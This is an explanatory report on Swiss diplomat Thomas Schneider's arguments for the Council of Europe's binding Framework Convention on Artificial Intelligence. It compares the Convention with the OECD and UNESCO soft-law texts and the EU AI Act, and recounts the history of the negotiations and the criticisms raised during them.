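# Thomas Schneider's case for a binding AI treaty

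## The voluntary principles, the treaty and Schneider's part in it

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. He led the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) of the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states. The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The negotiators wanted people's existing human rights to be protected when someone develops or uses an AI system, and the Convention creates no new ones. It sets out principles for this protection, including transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy.

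When work on the treaty started, governments had already endorsed several sets of AI principles, all of them voluntary. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, slides for a talk in Luxembourg, Schneider (2024) listed the main ones and asked below them, "Soft Law & self-regulation is necessary - but is it sufficient?" He thinks it is not, and he wants binding law in addition to the voluntary principles. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the voluntary texts already contained.

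### The legal terms

Soft law means principles, recommendations and guidelines that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them, though a government that ignores them may damage its reputation. A binding treaty is a written agreement that, once in force, creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. The Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and principles and lets each state largely choose how to meet them.

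A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. It becomes a Party later, when it ratifies the treaty and so agrees to be bound by it. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament, and years can pass between the two steps. The European Union signed the Convention in September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

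### What the OECD and UNESCO recommend

The older of the two main voluntary texts is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first AI standard agreed between governments. The first half sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The second half makes five recommendations to governments, ranging from investing in research to preparing workers for change and co-operating across borders. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up. By July 2021, 46 governments had signed up, counting OECD members, according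 to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*.

The voluntary principles use "should" throughout. For example, developers and operators should give people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge its output. Schneider's slides list nearly the same point among the contents of the Convention, where it is one of a set of obligations on states. On this point at least, the treaty differs from the principles more in legal form than in substance.

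The OECD says its Recommendations "are not legally binding" but express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. It can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts them, but its members chose a Recommendation for AI.

A committee of the OECD must report to the organisation's Council on how governments apply the voluntary principles. Its first report, in 2024, concluded that governments were implementing them and that they remained relevant, though this was the judgement of the body that had drafted them. The report also led to revisions, including on misinformation and the safe shutdown of misbehaving systems. The OECD had already rewritten its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to cover generative AI, and both sets of changes came faster than treaty amendments usually do.

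UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) involves more states and covers more subjects. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text on 23 November 2021. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote. The Recommendation covers eleven policy areas, from data and health to gender and the environment. Its key clause recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis" and take whatever legislative or other measures this may require.

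The monitoring provisions are equally mild. Each state should evaluate its own AI policies "according to their specific conditions", and it "may wish to consider" bodies such as an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO offers tools, chiefly a method for assessing an AI system's ethical impact and another for assessing a country's readiness. None of this lets another government or a citizen hold a state to the text.

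The Council of Europe had by then produced its own soft law, including a charter on AI in the courts (2018), a declaration on manipulative algorithms (2019) and a recommendation on algorithms and human rights (2020).

### How the Council of Europe came to negotiate a treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though people often confuse them. The EU has 27 members and makes laws that apply in all of them, such as its AI Act. The Council of Europe, which European governments founded in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, cannot legislate. It works mainly through treaties, which each state is free to join or not. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a court in Strasbourg rules on cases. A Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, makes the organisation's decisions. Switzerland belongs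 to the Council of Europe but not to the EU. States outside Europe can join many of the Council's treaties, which mattered a great deal to the AI negotiations.

The idea of a legal standard on AI goes back to the ministers' 2019 meeting in Helsinki, as the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General recalled in *High Level Segment*, a speech for the CAI's inaugural meeting. On 11 September 2019 the ministers set up a temporary body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to find out whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain.

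CAHAI's members disagreed at first on how far to go. The Council of Europe's minutes of an October 2020 drafting meeting record that some wanted the study to keep all options open and favour none. Others replied that a bare list of options would give the committee no guidance. The second group largely prevailed. CAHAI adopted the study in December 2020, after a three-day online meeting of more than 200 people, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

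The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021) found that human rights law already applied to AI, but that no treaty dealt with AI specifically. Several safeguards that CAHAI thought essential, such as human oversight and explainability, had no explicit legal guarantee. CAHAI then compared four ways of filling these gaps.

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing treaties, such as the human rights convention or the data protection treaty (Convention 108+) | A protocol on human rights would give certainty without waiting for a court case; data protection authorities already exist and could take on AI | Slow; each treaty covers only part of the problem; the Strasbourg court already has too many cases |
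| Negotiate a new convention or framework convention | Duties enforceable under international law; common rules across borders; legal certainty for states and companies | Could take years; no state has to ratify; rigid rules could deter states or hold back innovation |
| Adopt non-binding texts | Flexible, immediate, widely acceptable, easy to revise | No effective enforcement, responsibility or accountability |
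| Give practical support, such as a shared model for impact assessments | Helps states apply the same standards in the same way | A new benchmarking institute might add little to existing standards bodies |

CAHAI acknowledged that a state can vote for a convention and sign it but never ratify it, and that nobody can oblige it to hurry. It also warned in its study that without support from countries outside Europe, a treaty could split international rules further. CAHAI nevertheless concluded that the right framework would probably combine binding and non-binding instruments: a treaty with general principles, and more detailed texts for particular sectors, which governments could revise less formally. Schneider's later support for both binding and soft law therefore matches CAHAI's position, which predates his chairmanship.

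CAHAI's main evidence against relying on soft law alone was a survey in which two consultants compared 116 documents on ethical AI. The documents agreed on generic principles but differed sharply on how to apply them. Transparency, the most popular principle, could mean publishing source code, opening the training data to audit, or something else. CAHAI added that ethics guidelines depend entirely on the goodwill of those involved, and that companies may use self-regulation to keep mandatory rules away.

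These points are reasonable, but they are stronger objections to guidelines that companies write for themselves than to a recommendation that governments adopt together and review. The OECD's text was nineteen months old when CAHAI finished, and UNESCO's was still a draft, so nobody could yet have shown that states were ignoring either. The argument rested on incentives and enforcement rather than a record of failure. The Council of Europe also had some interest in favouring a treaty, since making treaties is a central part of its work. CAHAI itself noted that a binding instrument would make the organisation's work unique among the international initiatives of the time.

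At a session held by video from Hamburg in May 2021, the ministers also stressed the Council of Europe's role in developing new legally binding standards, according to the organisation's review of that year. *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* quotes CAHAI's final recommendations, which called for "a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one that applies across all sectors. The ministers then created the CAI to replace CAHAI.

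### The committee's mandate and the dates

The CAI's terms of reference, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, required it to set up an international negotiation and work out "an appropriate legal framework" on AI. The framework had to be based on the Council of Europe's standards and be "conducive to innovation". Under the terms, it "can be composed of" a binding instrument and further binding or non-binding texts. Hanne Juncher, a director at the Council of Europe, later described the mandate more firmly in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), as an instruction to negotiate a legally binding treaty with global reach.

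At its first meeting, in Rome on 4–6 April 2022, the committee elected Schneider as chair. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), it also unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument that interested non-member states could join, so Schneider did not have to persuade the members to support a treaty. They asked him to prepare a first draft.

He circulated that "zero draft" on 30 June 2022, and negotiations on it began in January 2023. Each member state had one vote. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part as observers and could speak but not vote. The European Union negotiated for its 27 members. By Juncher's count, nearly 70 representatives of civil society, business and universities could comment and propose wording.

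The CAI agreed the text on 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the Convention for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Nine states signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also signed, bringing the total to ten signatures. Schneider's slides list 36 countries, counting each of the EU's 27 members separately.

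### Schneider's posts and the limits of a chair's role

Schneider works for the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, where he has long run international relations. His current title there is co-director of international affairs, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026). He chaired the CAI from April 2022 to September 2024 and later served as its vice-chair. In 2026 the new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over the CAI's work. At its first meeting, that April, it elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair.

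These posts make it hard to find out what Schneider himself thinks. *AI regulation*, an early 2024 article by Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, quotes him as saying that he acted as a moderator and service provider and could not voice his own opinion. When in doubt, he said, he would rather add one more amendment to a document, even one with no chance of a majority. The article also repeats a claim by unnamed sources, first reported by the news site Euractiv, that the chair and the secretariat had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observers. Schneider called this unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their position. Anonymous complaints are hard to assess from outside, but "moderator" understates his role, because he also prepared the drafts and so had some say in what the others argued about.

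The list of participants from Rome names Schneider as both chair and head of the Swiss delegation. Swissinfo reported that the delegation later sided with the United States on one disputed point, preferring a treaty that would bind public authorities but leave each government more freedom over private companies. This was the Swiss government's position, so it is weak evidence of Schneider's own view. The drafts he prepared are also weak evidence, because they had to accommodate dozens of governments.

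Schneider's talks and interviews are the better guide to his views, especially those he gave after September 2024, when he no longer had to stay neutral as chair. The Luxembourg slides date from two months after he stepped down. Even then, he was a serving Swiss official discussing a treaty he had spent more than two years negotiating, and he had good reason to want governments to ratify it.

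## Schneider's argument for adding binding law to voluntary rules

Schneider has made his case across an essay, some slides, several panel discussions, an interview and a speech, all from between 2024 and 2026. His argument has four premises. First, voluntary rules are necessary but not enough on their own. Second, the rights people already have must also protect them when someone uses AI. Third, competition pushes companies to the limit of what the rules allow. Fourth, AI crosses borders, so different countries' rules have to work together. He concludes that governments need binding commitments as well as voluntary principles. This report has reconstructed the order of the premises and some of the links between them.

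Schneider's longest written version of this argument is his June 2024 essay in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the London policy institute Chatham House. He was still chairing the CAI at the time, but the negotiators had already agreed the text of the Convention.

### Voluntary rules and the problem of speed

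In the Chatham House essay, Schneider argued that soft law was not sufficient. Because AI changes fast and crosses borders, he wrote, countries need to share certain values and make "binding commitments to respect and live up to them". He called a binding commitment a necessary first step but not a sufficient one. The slides he showed in Luxembourg five months later, in November 2024, left open whether soft law was sufficient.

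The lawyer Marco Pasqua explains what soft law does better in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, a post for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. Organisations can agree and revise it faster than parliaments can pass laws. Companies and civil society can take part in the drafting more easily, which makes them more likely to accept the result. Governments can test an idea, such as algorithm audits, before making it law.

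Schneider largely agrees that lawmaking is too slow. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), he said that legislative procedures could no longer keep up with technological development. His essay proposes that regulators work in small, fast steps, like software updates, and perhaps use AI to help write the rules. Treaties are among the slowest kinds of law, so this reasoning could count against the binding treaty he supports.

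Schneider replies that a treaty can stay general. The Luxembourg slides describe the Convention as "essentially technology neutral", meaning its principles do not depend on any particular kind of AI system. In December 2024 he told the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, that a convention that should last ten years, or preferably twenty, has to be very general, according to the captions in IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). The detail goes into texts that governments can revise more easily, mainly HUDERIA, the CAI's non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When he spoke, the committee had just adopted 20 pages of guidance on HUDERIA and planned a longer document, with questionnaires, for 2025.

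This addresses the worry that a treaty will go out of date, but not the worry about delay. In February 2026, more than seventeen months after the Convention opened for signature, Schneider was still only hoping it would enter into force "very soon". By then, governments had had the HUDERIA guidance for over a year. General wording also has a drawback, since a principle broad enough to suit any technology leaves each government to decide much of what it means in practice.

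Pasqua does not think soft law can replace binding law. He writes that companies and states may ignore soft law when commercial or political pressure is strong, and that only binding law can prohibit an abusive use of AI or give its victims a remedy.

### Existing rights and missing procedures

Remedies matter to Schneider's second premise, which is about rights that people already have. ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes him at a 2024 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, saying that the negotiators created no new rights because they wanted "not to reinvent the wheel". In Luxembourg he suggested that regulators first ask what is really new about AI and what current rules fail to cover.

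Schneider says in his essay that human rights law already applies to AI, so it isn't clear why anyone needs another treaty. He does not answer this directly, but his slides suggest that one is needed because people may have a right and no practical way to use it. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic origin. Many countries already forbid this, but she will struggle to prove it if the bank kept no record of how the system works. Schneider notes in the essay that sometimes not even a system's creators understand how it produces its results. His slides list, among the Convention's contents, a duty to document relevant information and make it available, and an effective way for people to complain to the authorities.

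This is a good reason for binding law. A voluntary principle can encourage the bank to keep records, but it gives the customer no legal claim to see them. It is a weaker reason for a treaty, because a national parliament could impose the same duties, and the European Convention on Human Rights already binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. A new treaty would add the most in countries outside the Convention, or where a government would otherwise do nothing.

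### Competition between companies

The point about competition comes from a short exchange on 19 June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, where Schneider moderated a panel of negotiators. Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer who led Spain's delegation, said there was no real conflict between innovation and human rights, because innovators should respect rights from the start.

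Schneider disagreed "as an economist". He said that in capitalist societies the stronger and more agile company gets rich and the slow one disappears, so companies that cannot go against human rights still have an incentive to go to the limit. He then stopped himself because he was there to moderate. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) records the exchange in an automatic transcript, so his exact words are uncertain.

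He did not say that competition calls for binding rules, but that conclusion is easy to infer from what he said. If a careful company loses business to careless rivals, a voluntary code puts the companies that follow it at a disadvantage, while a law applies to all of them. Brendan Dowling, an ambassador for Australia, which also took part in the negotiations, came closer to making this argument at the Internet Governance Forum. He said governments had trusted software and social media companies to put safety and rights first, and had learned "the hard way" that this was a mistake.

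Schneider also thinks regulation can help business. In the SATW interview, he said that markets need certain rules to function, that investors need stable conditions, and that companies need the public to trust that someone will limit the damage. He thinks good regulation meets these needs with as little bureaucracy as possible.

All of this supports regulation, but not necessarily a treaty, since any country can regulate the companies on its own territory. Competition becomes a reason for a treaty only if governments also compete, by keeping their rules lax to attract investment. Schneider came close to making this point when SATW asked him about a worldwide shift from avoiding risks to racing for investment. Speaking for Switzerland, he said the country must find new and convincing arguments for why everyone is better off keeping to certain rules. A treaty between states also helps only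 as far as it makes them regulate companies, and Swissinfo reported that American industry groups lobbied against binding rules of that kind.

### AI across borders

Developers can copy an AI system and send it to another country almost instantly. Schneider pointed out at EuroDIG that most AI systems come from outside the EU, and this was one of his reasons for wanting a treaty that countries outside it could join. A government that acts alone can control what companies sell on its territory, but it has little say in how they build the systems.

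Schneider does not want every country to have the same rules. His essay distinguishes a concerted response from a uniform one, and he often says that rules should be "interoperable", meaning that they should fit together even where they differ. In Luxembourg he compared the EU's AI Act with the voluntary commitments and executive order then in use in the United States, and with Britain's reliance on its existing regulators. He thought these approaches had similar aims and that each reflected local political and legal traditions.

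This premise supports an international agreement more directly than the other three, since no country can make its rules fit with everyone else's by itself. It is less clear whether the agreement has to be binding. According to Pasqua, the OECD's database listed more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives in over 80 countries by 2025 that were in line with the OECD's voluntary principles, so countries have found a lot of common ground without a treaty. But the list is little evidence of how governments carry out their policies, and a government can drop a policy more easily than it can leave a treaty.

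Schneider's essay cites the cross-border nature of AI as a reason for binding commitments, but it does not explain why voluntary co-ordination would fail. Adding the point about rights makes the case stronger, because people need protection they can enforce, and the systems that affect them often come from countries whose laws they cannot influence. Neither point justifies a treaty on its own.

### The engine analogy

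Schneider often explains his view of regulation by comparing AI with engines. He told another EuroDIG session that after ChatGPT appeared, Swiss journalists and members of parliament kept asking him what to do about AI. They tended to want one law or one government office that would solve everything. His longest spoken answer is in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024).

Schneider argues that engines took over physical labour and that AI is taking over repetitive mental labour. Over some 200 years, societies have developed thousands of technical standards, laws and unwritten customs for engines, rather than a single "engine law" or a UN agency. Some apply to the machines, others to their operators, the fuel, or the roads and other infrastructure, and others protect people the machines might harm. Regulators focus more on what an engine does in a particular machine than on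 the engine itself.

Countries have also harmonised some of these rules much more than others. Pilots follow the same procedures to land a plane anywhere in the world, but road rules vary. The British drive on the left, and the Germans keep some roads without a speed limit, partly because they see it as a matter of freedom and partly, Schneider suggested, for the image of their car industry. The British can still drive their cars on the Continent, and it more or less works.

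For AI, this means separate rules for separate uses. Schneider said that software that recognises faces or emotions may solve a serious problem in medicine but be a disaster elsewhere. He also said that the Convention offers only abstract guidance on such cases, and that countries have to work out the concrete answers for each setting.

Schneider therefore sees the treaty as one instrument among many. He said this in Luxembourg and repeated it fifteen months later, on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He said in Delhi that no single institution or instrument would solve every problem. The Convention would become "one important instrument", and many more binding and non-binding norms, including sector-specific ones, would have to complement it. He was also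 there to promote the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, so he was speaking partly for his government.

The analogy with engines has a weakness as an argument for the Convention, because taken literally it might support separate agreements on medical AI and self-driving cars rather than one convention on all AI. There is no general treaty on engines, and nobody seems to want one. When countries needed common rules for aircraft, they negotiated a treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944.

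Schneider says the analogy between AI and engines is "far from perfect". AI systems are not physical objects, so people can copy them at will and use them anywhere. They can also learn and change, and the same system can serve very different purposes. For these reasons, he thinks countries will probably have to harmonise their rules for AI more than they did for engines.

These differences help his case more than the similarities do. An airline cannot easily use a jet engine for another purpose, but a company can use the same language model to screen job applicants and to advise patients. An agreement about a single sector would cover only some of the model's uses, which is a reason to have some general principles as well.

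### Whether national law should come first

Some governments thought a treaty was premature. Hernández Ramos said at EuroDIG that many of them did not want a binding international text before they had detailed laws of their own. This is sensible, because legislators who have tried out a rule at home know better what they are agreeing to, and a government that signs first may find that its parliament will not support the treaty.

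The negotiators responded by writing principles general enough for states to accept before they had passed their own laws. Hernández Ramos said that he and others had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI, but gave it up because some governments would have struggled to win support for it at home.

David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, described the same problem at the IGF session. He said a treaty normally raises existing national standards, but most countries had no AI law, so the negotiators had "no floor" and had to create one. Schneider agreed that they had started from scratch and called this both a challenge and an opportunity.

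The two delegates disagreed about how much the EU's AI Act had mattered. Hernández Ramos thought the Convention would have been impossible without it, because EU members could accept loose wording on companies once the Act had settled the matter for them. Fairchild said the Convention had not needed the Act, and that Canada had no interest in European law when it signed an international treaty. Each may be right about their own side, since detailed law did in effect come first for the EU's members.

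The negotiators were able to agree because the wording was general, but that does not show that agreeing early was better than waiting. Perhaps the best reason to agree early is that governments find it hard to change detailed laws once passed, so countries that legislate separately may get stuck with conflicting rules.

Switzerland is working in the other order. Its government decided to ratify the Convention and to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. Schneider told SATW that the draft is to deal mainly with the public sector, with binding rules for private companies where fundamental rights require them. Meanwhile, his office is working with companies on voluntary measures such as codes of conduct.

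### Schneider's doubts about rules on disinformation

Schneider does not favour detailed binding rules on every subject. In February 2024, while negotiations were still under way, the Italian news agency ANSA reported that the Council of Europe wanted a global ban on AI practices that undermine democracy, including amplifying disinformation. It quoted Schneider as calling this a "clear signal".

He sounded much more doubtful at EuroDIG that June, although the audience had ranked misinformation and manipulation as its top worries about AI in a poll earlier that day. He asked whether people really wanted a treaty that obliged states to regulate the media on what is true. In Switzerland, he said, it would be impossible for the state to tell the media what was right or wrong. His emphasis had clearly changed, but the two statements do not quite contradict each other. The talk of a ban is ANSA's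 wording, and a government could restrict the use of AI to spread false stories without supervising newspapers.

Hernández Ramos replied that states might not need to regulate the media at all. A treaty could require them to ensure that people can form their opinions freely, and judges could apply this principle case by case. He argued that recognising a particular deepfake is easier than writing a general rule against misinformation. This approach depends on independent courts, which some of the governments most eager to punish "false" news do not have. Dowling similarly warned in December that some countries use the fear of disinformation as an excuse to censor political speech.

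In the end the Convention dealt with the subject only through a general duty to protect democratic processes. Schneider explained at the IGF session that it does not go into detail because countries organise those processes so differently.

Schneider's doubts about a detailed binding rule on disinformation do not fit easily with the rest of his argument. Disinformation crosses borders at least as easily as AI systems do, and companies that compete for attention can profit from it. If competition and borders were enough to justify a detailed binding rule, they would justify one on disinformation. He seems to also require, without saying so, that states be able to agree on what they are forbidding and that the rule not give them a dangerous power over what people say. A duty to keep records or hear complaints meets these requirements fairly easily, but a legal definition of disinformation probably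 does not.

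## What a framework convention is and why this form was chosen

The Convention is a framework convention because it handles most subjects much as it handles disinformation, by setting a general duty and leaving each state to work out the details. "Framework" refers to how general the duties are, and they are still binding. The Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms lists framework conventions beside ordinary conventions, agreements, charters and codes, and classifies them all as treaties under international law, so a state that ratifies one must carry it out.

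### Two kinds of framework convention

Some framework conventions are general treaties that governments expect to add detail to later. InforMEA's *Framework convention*, an entry in a United Nations guide to environmental treaties, describes a convention that sets up the organisation and decision-making for later agreements, such as protocols, which are further treaties that add to the main one or change it. In the 1992 climate convention, for example, governments agreed on the aim of preventing dangerous climate change but set no binding limit on any country's emissions. They added binding targets for industrialised countries five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol, so the targets did not bind it.

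In other framework conventions, governments agree on aims and each pursues them by its own means. The Council of Europe's 1995 treaty on national minorities, now in force in 38 states, works this way. According to the Council of Europe's *About the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*, "framework" refers to the room states have to adapt the treaty to their own situation through national laws and policies. According to its explanatory report, the treaty mostly contains "programme-type provisions", meaning objectives that governments undertake to pursue. A member of a minority therefore usually cannot win a case in a national court on the treaty alone, because the government has to act on it first. The treaty is also a precedent for what Schneider wants, since governments wrote it to turn earlier political commitments into legal obligations.

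The AI Convention has features of both kinds but is closer to the minorities treaty. In its preamble (Council of Europe, 2024), the states recognise its "framework character" and say that further instruments "may" supplement it, but they do not promise to negotiate any or set a date. An earlier Council of Europe draft was slightly more definite and mentioned further "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. Unless governments agree on such additions, each Party has to work out the details of the general duties within its own country.

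### What states have to do

Under Article 1, each Party must "adopt or maintain" laws, administrative rules or other measures that put the Convention into effect. The word "maintain" means that a state whose existing laws already do this need not pass new ones. According to the explanatory report published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the measures can include official guidance, court rulings and even texts without legal force. They should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. The report helps readers understand the Convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

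The seven principles in Articles 7 to 13 are deliberately general, and the duties attached to them vary in strength. Parties must have measures "to ensure" accountability for harm, but they need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems. The Convention only "calls upon" them to enable supervised environments for testing new systems.

The articles on remedies and risk are more concrete. Articles 14 and 15 cover information, complaints and procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system affects. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring and written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of people whose rights are at stake. Each Party must also assess whether to ban or suspend any use of AI that it considers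 incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the decision is left to the Party.

Closing the EuroDIG panel in June 2024, Schneider said that the "what" of the Convention was clear, while states had "quite an option in the how". David Fairchild, the Canadian delegate, had made the same point by comparing the treaty to a requirement that a country have a cat to catch mice. He said nobody minds what colour the cat is or whether it has a tail, as long as it catches them.

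Fairchild's image suits the article on risk, because a state can organise its risk assessments however it likes as long as they work. But the image depends on the Parties agreeing on what they must achieve. The explanatory report lets each Party judge whether a system affects human rights "significantly", and that judgement determines whether some of the main duties apply. What the convention requires is therefore less clear than Schneider suggested.

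The convention's duties are worded generally, but Stoyanova, a lawyer at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they have to be read together with human rights law, which can make them more demanding than they look.

### How states can change the Convention

Any Party can propose an amendment, as can the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties, where the Parties will meet. An amendment approved by the Committee takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, so a single Party can block a change, and amendment becomes harder as more Parties join.

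A protocol avoids this problem because it binds only the states that ratify it, though some Parties may then have more duties than others. The Convention has no special procedure for protocols, but the Council of Europe has used protocols to extend older treaties. The 2001 cybercrime convention has two, from 2003 and 2022, and the second was still not in force when Woll wrote *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit* (2025). Fairchild said at EuroDIG that protocols could improve the AI Convention over time, but judging by the cybercrime convention, this could be slow.

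The Conference of the Parties can also recommend how to interpret the Convention. Its recommendations are not binding, but the explanatory report says that Parties should take them into account in good faith. Such recommendations are probably the quickest way to keep the Convention up to date, so the binding treaty will depend partly on soft law.

### An example: a refused benefit

Suppose a man claims a disability benefit. An AI system rates his claim as probably fraudulent, and an official refuses it largely for that reason. The state's responsibilities would differ under the UNESCO Recommendation, the Convention and the EU's AI Act.

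| | UNESCO Recommendation | The Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling him that AI played a part | The office should tell him | The state must have measures to inform him, "where appropriate and applicable" | The office must tell him |
| Explaining the decision | He should be able to get the reasons | He must be able to get enough information to contest the decision | He has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
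| Human involvement | He should be able to ask a member of staff to review and correct the decision | The state must ensure effective safeguards, which could include human review | Trained staff must oversee the system |
| Complaints | He should have access to a remedy | He must be able to complain to a competent authority | He can complain to the authority that supervises the system |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binds the state, which chooses its own measures | Applies directly in every EU country |

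UNESCO's voluntary text is the most specific of the three on human review. The Convention requires "effective procedural guarantees", and its explanatory report gives human review as an example of what those guarantees should include. Governments therefore accepted a legal duty that is vaguer than the standard they had already endorsed at UNESCO.

For the Convention to protect the man, the system must also be able to affect human rights significantly and must have "substantially informed" the decision. Each Party defines these terms for itself, consistently with human rights law. The explanatory report mentions welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations, so most governments would find it hard to argue that the Convention does not cover his case. A state that does not recognise social security as a human right could argue this more easily. The United States,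 for example, has never ratified the UN covenant that protects that right, although the man might still have a case there if the system discriminated against him.

The AI Act leaves governments much less choice than the Convention does. It classes systems that assess claims for essential public benefits as high-risk, and a public office must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses one. The rules for high-risk systems are among the last parts of the Act to take effect. Woll writes that the Act applies directly and carries penalties, while the Convention relies on co-operation and political accountability. Stoyanova notes that the EU plans to carry out the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU laws. In this example, the Convention would therefore add little for a man in Spain. It could add more in Switzerland or Canada, depending on the protection he already has under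 national law.

### Why the negotiators chose general terms

CAHAI's feasibility study distinguished a framework convention from an ordinary convention, which would impose more concrete duties and give rights to individuals. The study said that rigid rules could deter states or hold back innovation and, as Stoyanova notes, suggested that detailed duties might be premature. Some campaigners still preferred an ordinary convention. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group, told CAHAI that it mostly favoured one, partly because it would bring national laws closer together and improve supervision.

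According to Stoyanova, the first drafts of the treaty gave people a right to see the relevant records, a right to human review and a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft no longer contained the first two. The third lasted a little longer, but the final text only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people are told.

The negotiators chose general terms mainly because they wanted countries outside Europe to join. A purely European treaty could have built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court in Strasbourg, where people can bring cases against their own government. But the United States, Canada and Japan are outside the court's jurisdiction. Schneider wrote in his Chatham House essay that governments and campaigners in Europe had to realise that they could not simply transfer the European system to a global treaty. He argued that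 the more flexible the treaty was, the more countries would be able and willing to join.

Fairchild described a similar aim at EuroDIG, saying that Canada, as an observer, tried to keep the treaty applicable to as many states as possible. He estimated that Europe and the rest of the world agreed on about 99 per cent, but said there were clear differences on some points.

This meant Europeans gave up the chance to write more specific AI rights into a treaty of their own, but they lost no existing protection. The Strasbourg court can still apply the human rights convention when a government uses AI, and Stoyanova notes that it often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention.

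Schneider thought this was worth it. He told Swissinfo in early 2024 that the treaty had to be "conducive to innovation", which required the countries with the largest AI industries to take part. Otherwise, he said, Europe would remain a "closed club".

The strength of this argument depends on how likely those countries are to ratify. Swissinfo reported that US lawmakers thought US ratification unlikely because it needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Schneider replied that he did not know whether the United States would even sign. He said a signature would send a strong signal, and that it mattered to other countries that the Americans had taken part in the talks. The United States did sign, as did Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Some of them might have signed a stricter text too. If they never ratify, the Europeans will have accepted vaguer wording in return for little more than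 the signal sent by those signatures.

### Whether the mandate required a global treaty

Schneider also said that he had no choice, because the Council of Europe had instructed him to take a global approach. Swissinfo disputed this. The CAI's terms of reference called for "a global view of the subject" and consultation with international partners, but not for as many countries as possible to sign. Schneider answered that the negotiating partners wanted this, and that nobody had contradicted him when he said so on the committee's website.

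The record supports Schneider on the general aim of opening the treaty to states outside Europe. CAHAI had recommended drafting it so that they could join easily, the CAI had backed this at its first meeting, and the ministers had agreed to let interested non-European states take part in the negotiations. But none of this settled how much protection to give up to gain more signatures. That was a political judgement, and the mandate is no rebuttal to those who thought Schneider and the governments had got it wrong.

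### The closed drafting group

Critics also objected that governments discussed the wording in a drafting group closed to NGOs, academics and companies. These groups could comment on drafts and propose changes only in the wider plenary meetings. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank that followed the talks, called the exclusion a "red flag". Swissinfo contrasted the talks with those on the Council of Europe's data protection convention, in which campaigners had taken part alongside governments. It also reported that the new arrangement left NGOs unable to correct compromises that governments had already made.

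Schneider gave two reasons for it. He told Swissinfo that delegates need to feel comfortable before they can find a compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything. In his essay, he added that the states in the group were the ones that would have to get the treaty through their parliaments. He also noted that outsiders could comment before and after every drafting meeting. He called the leak of delegations' positions in early 2023 unacceptable.

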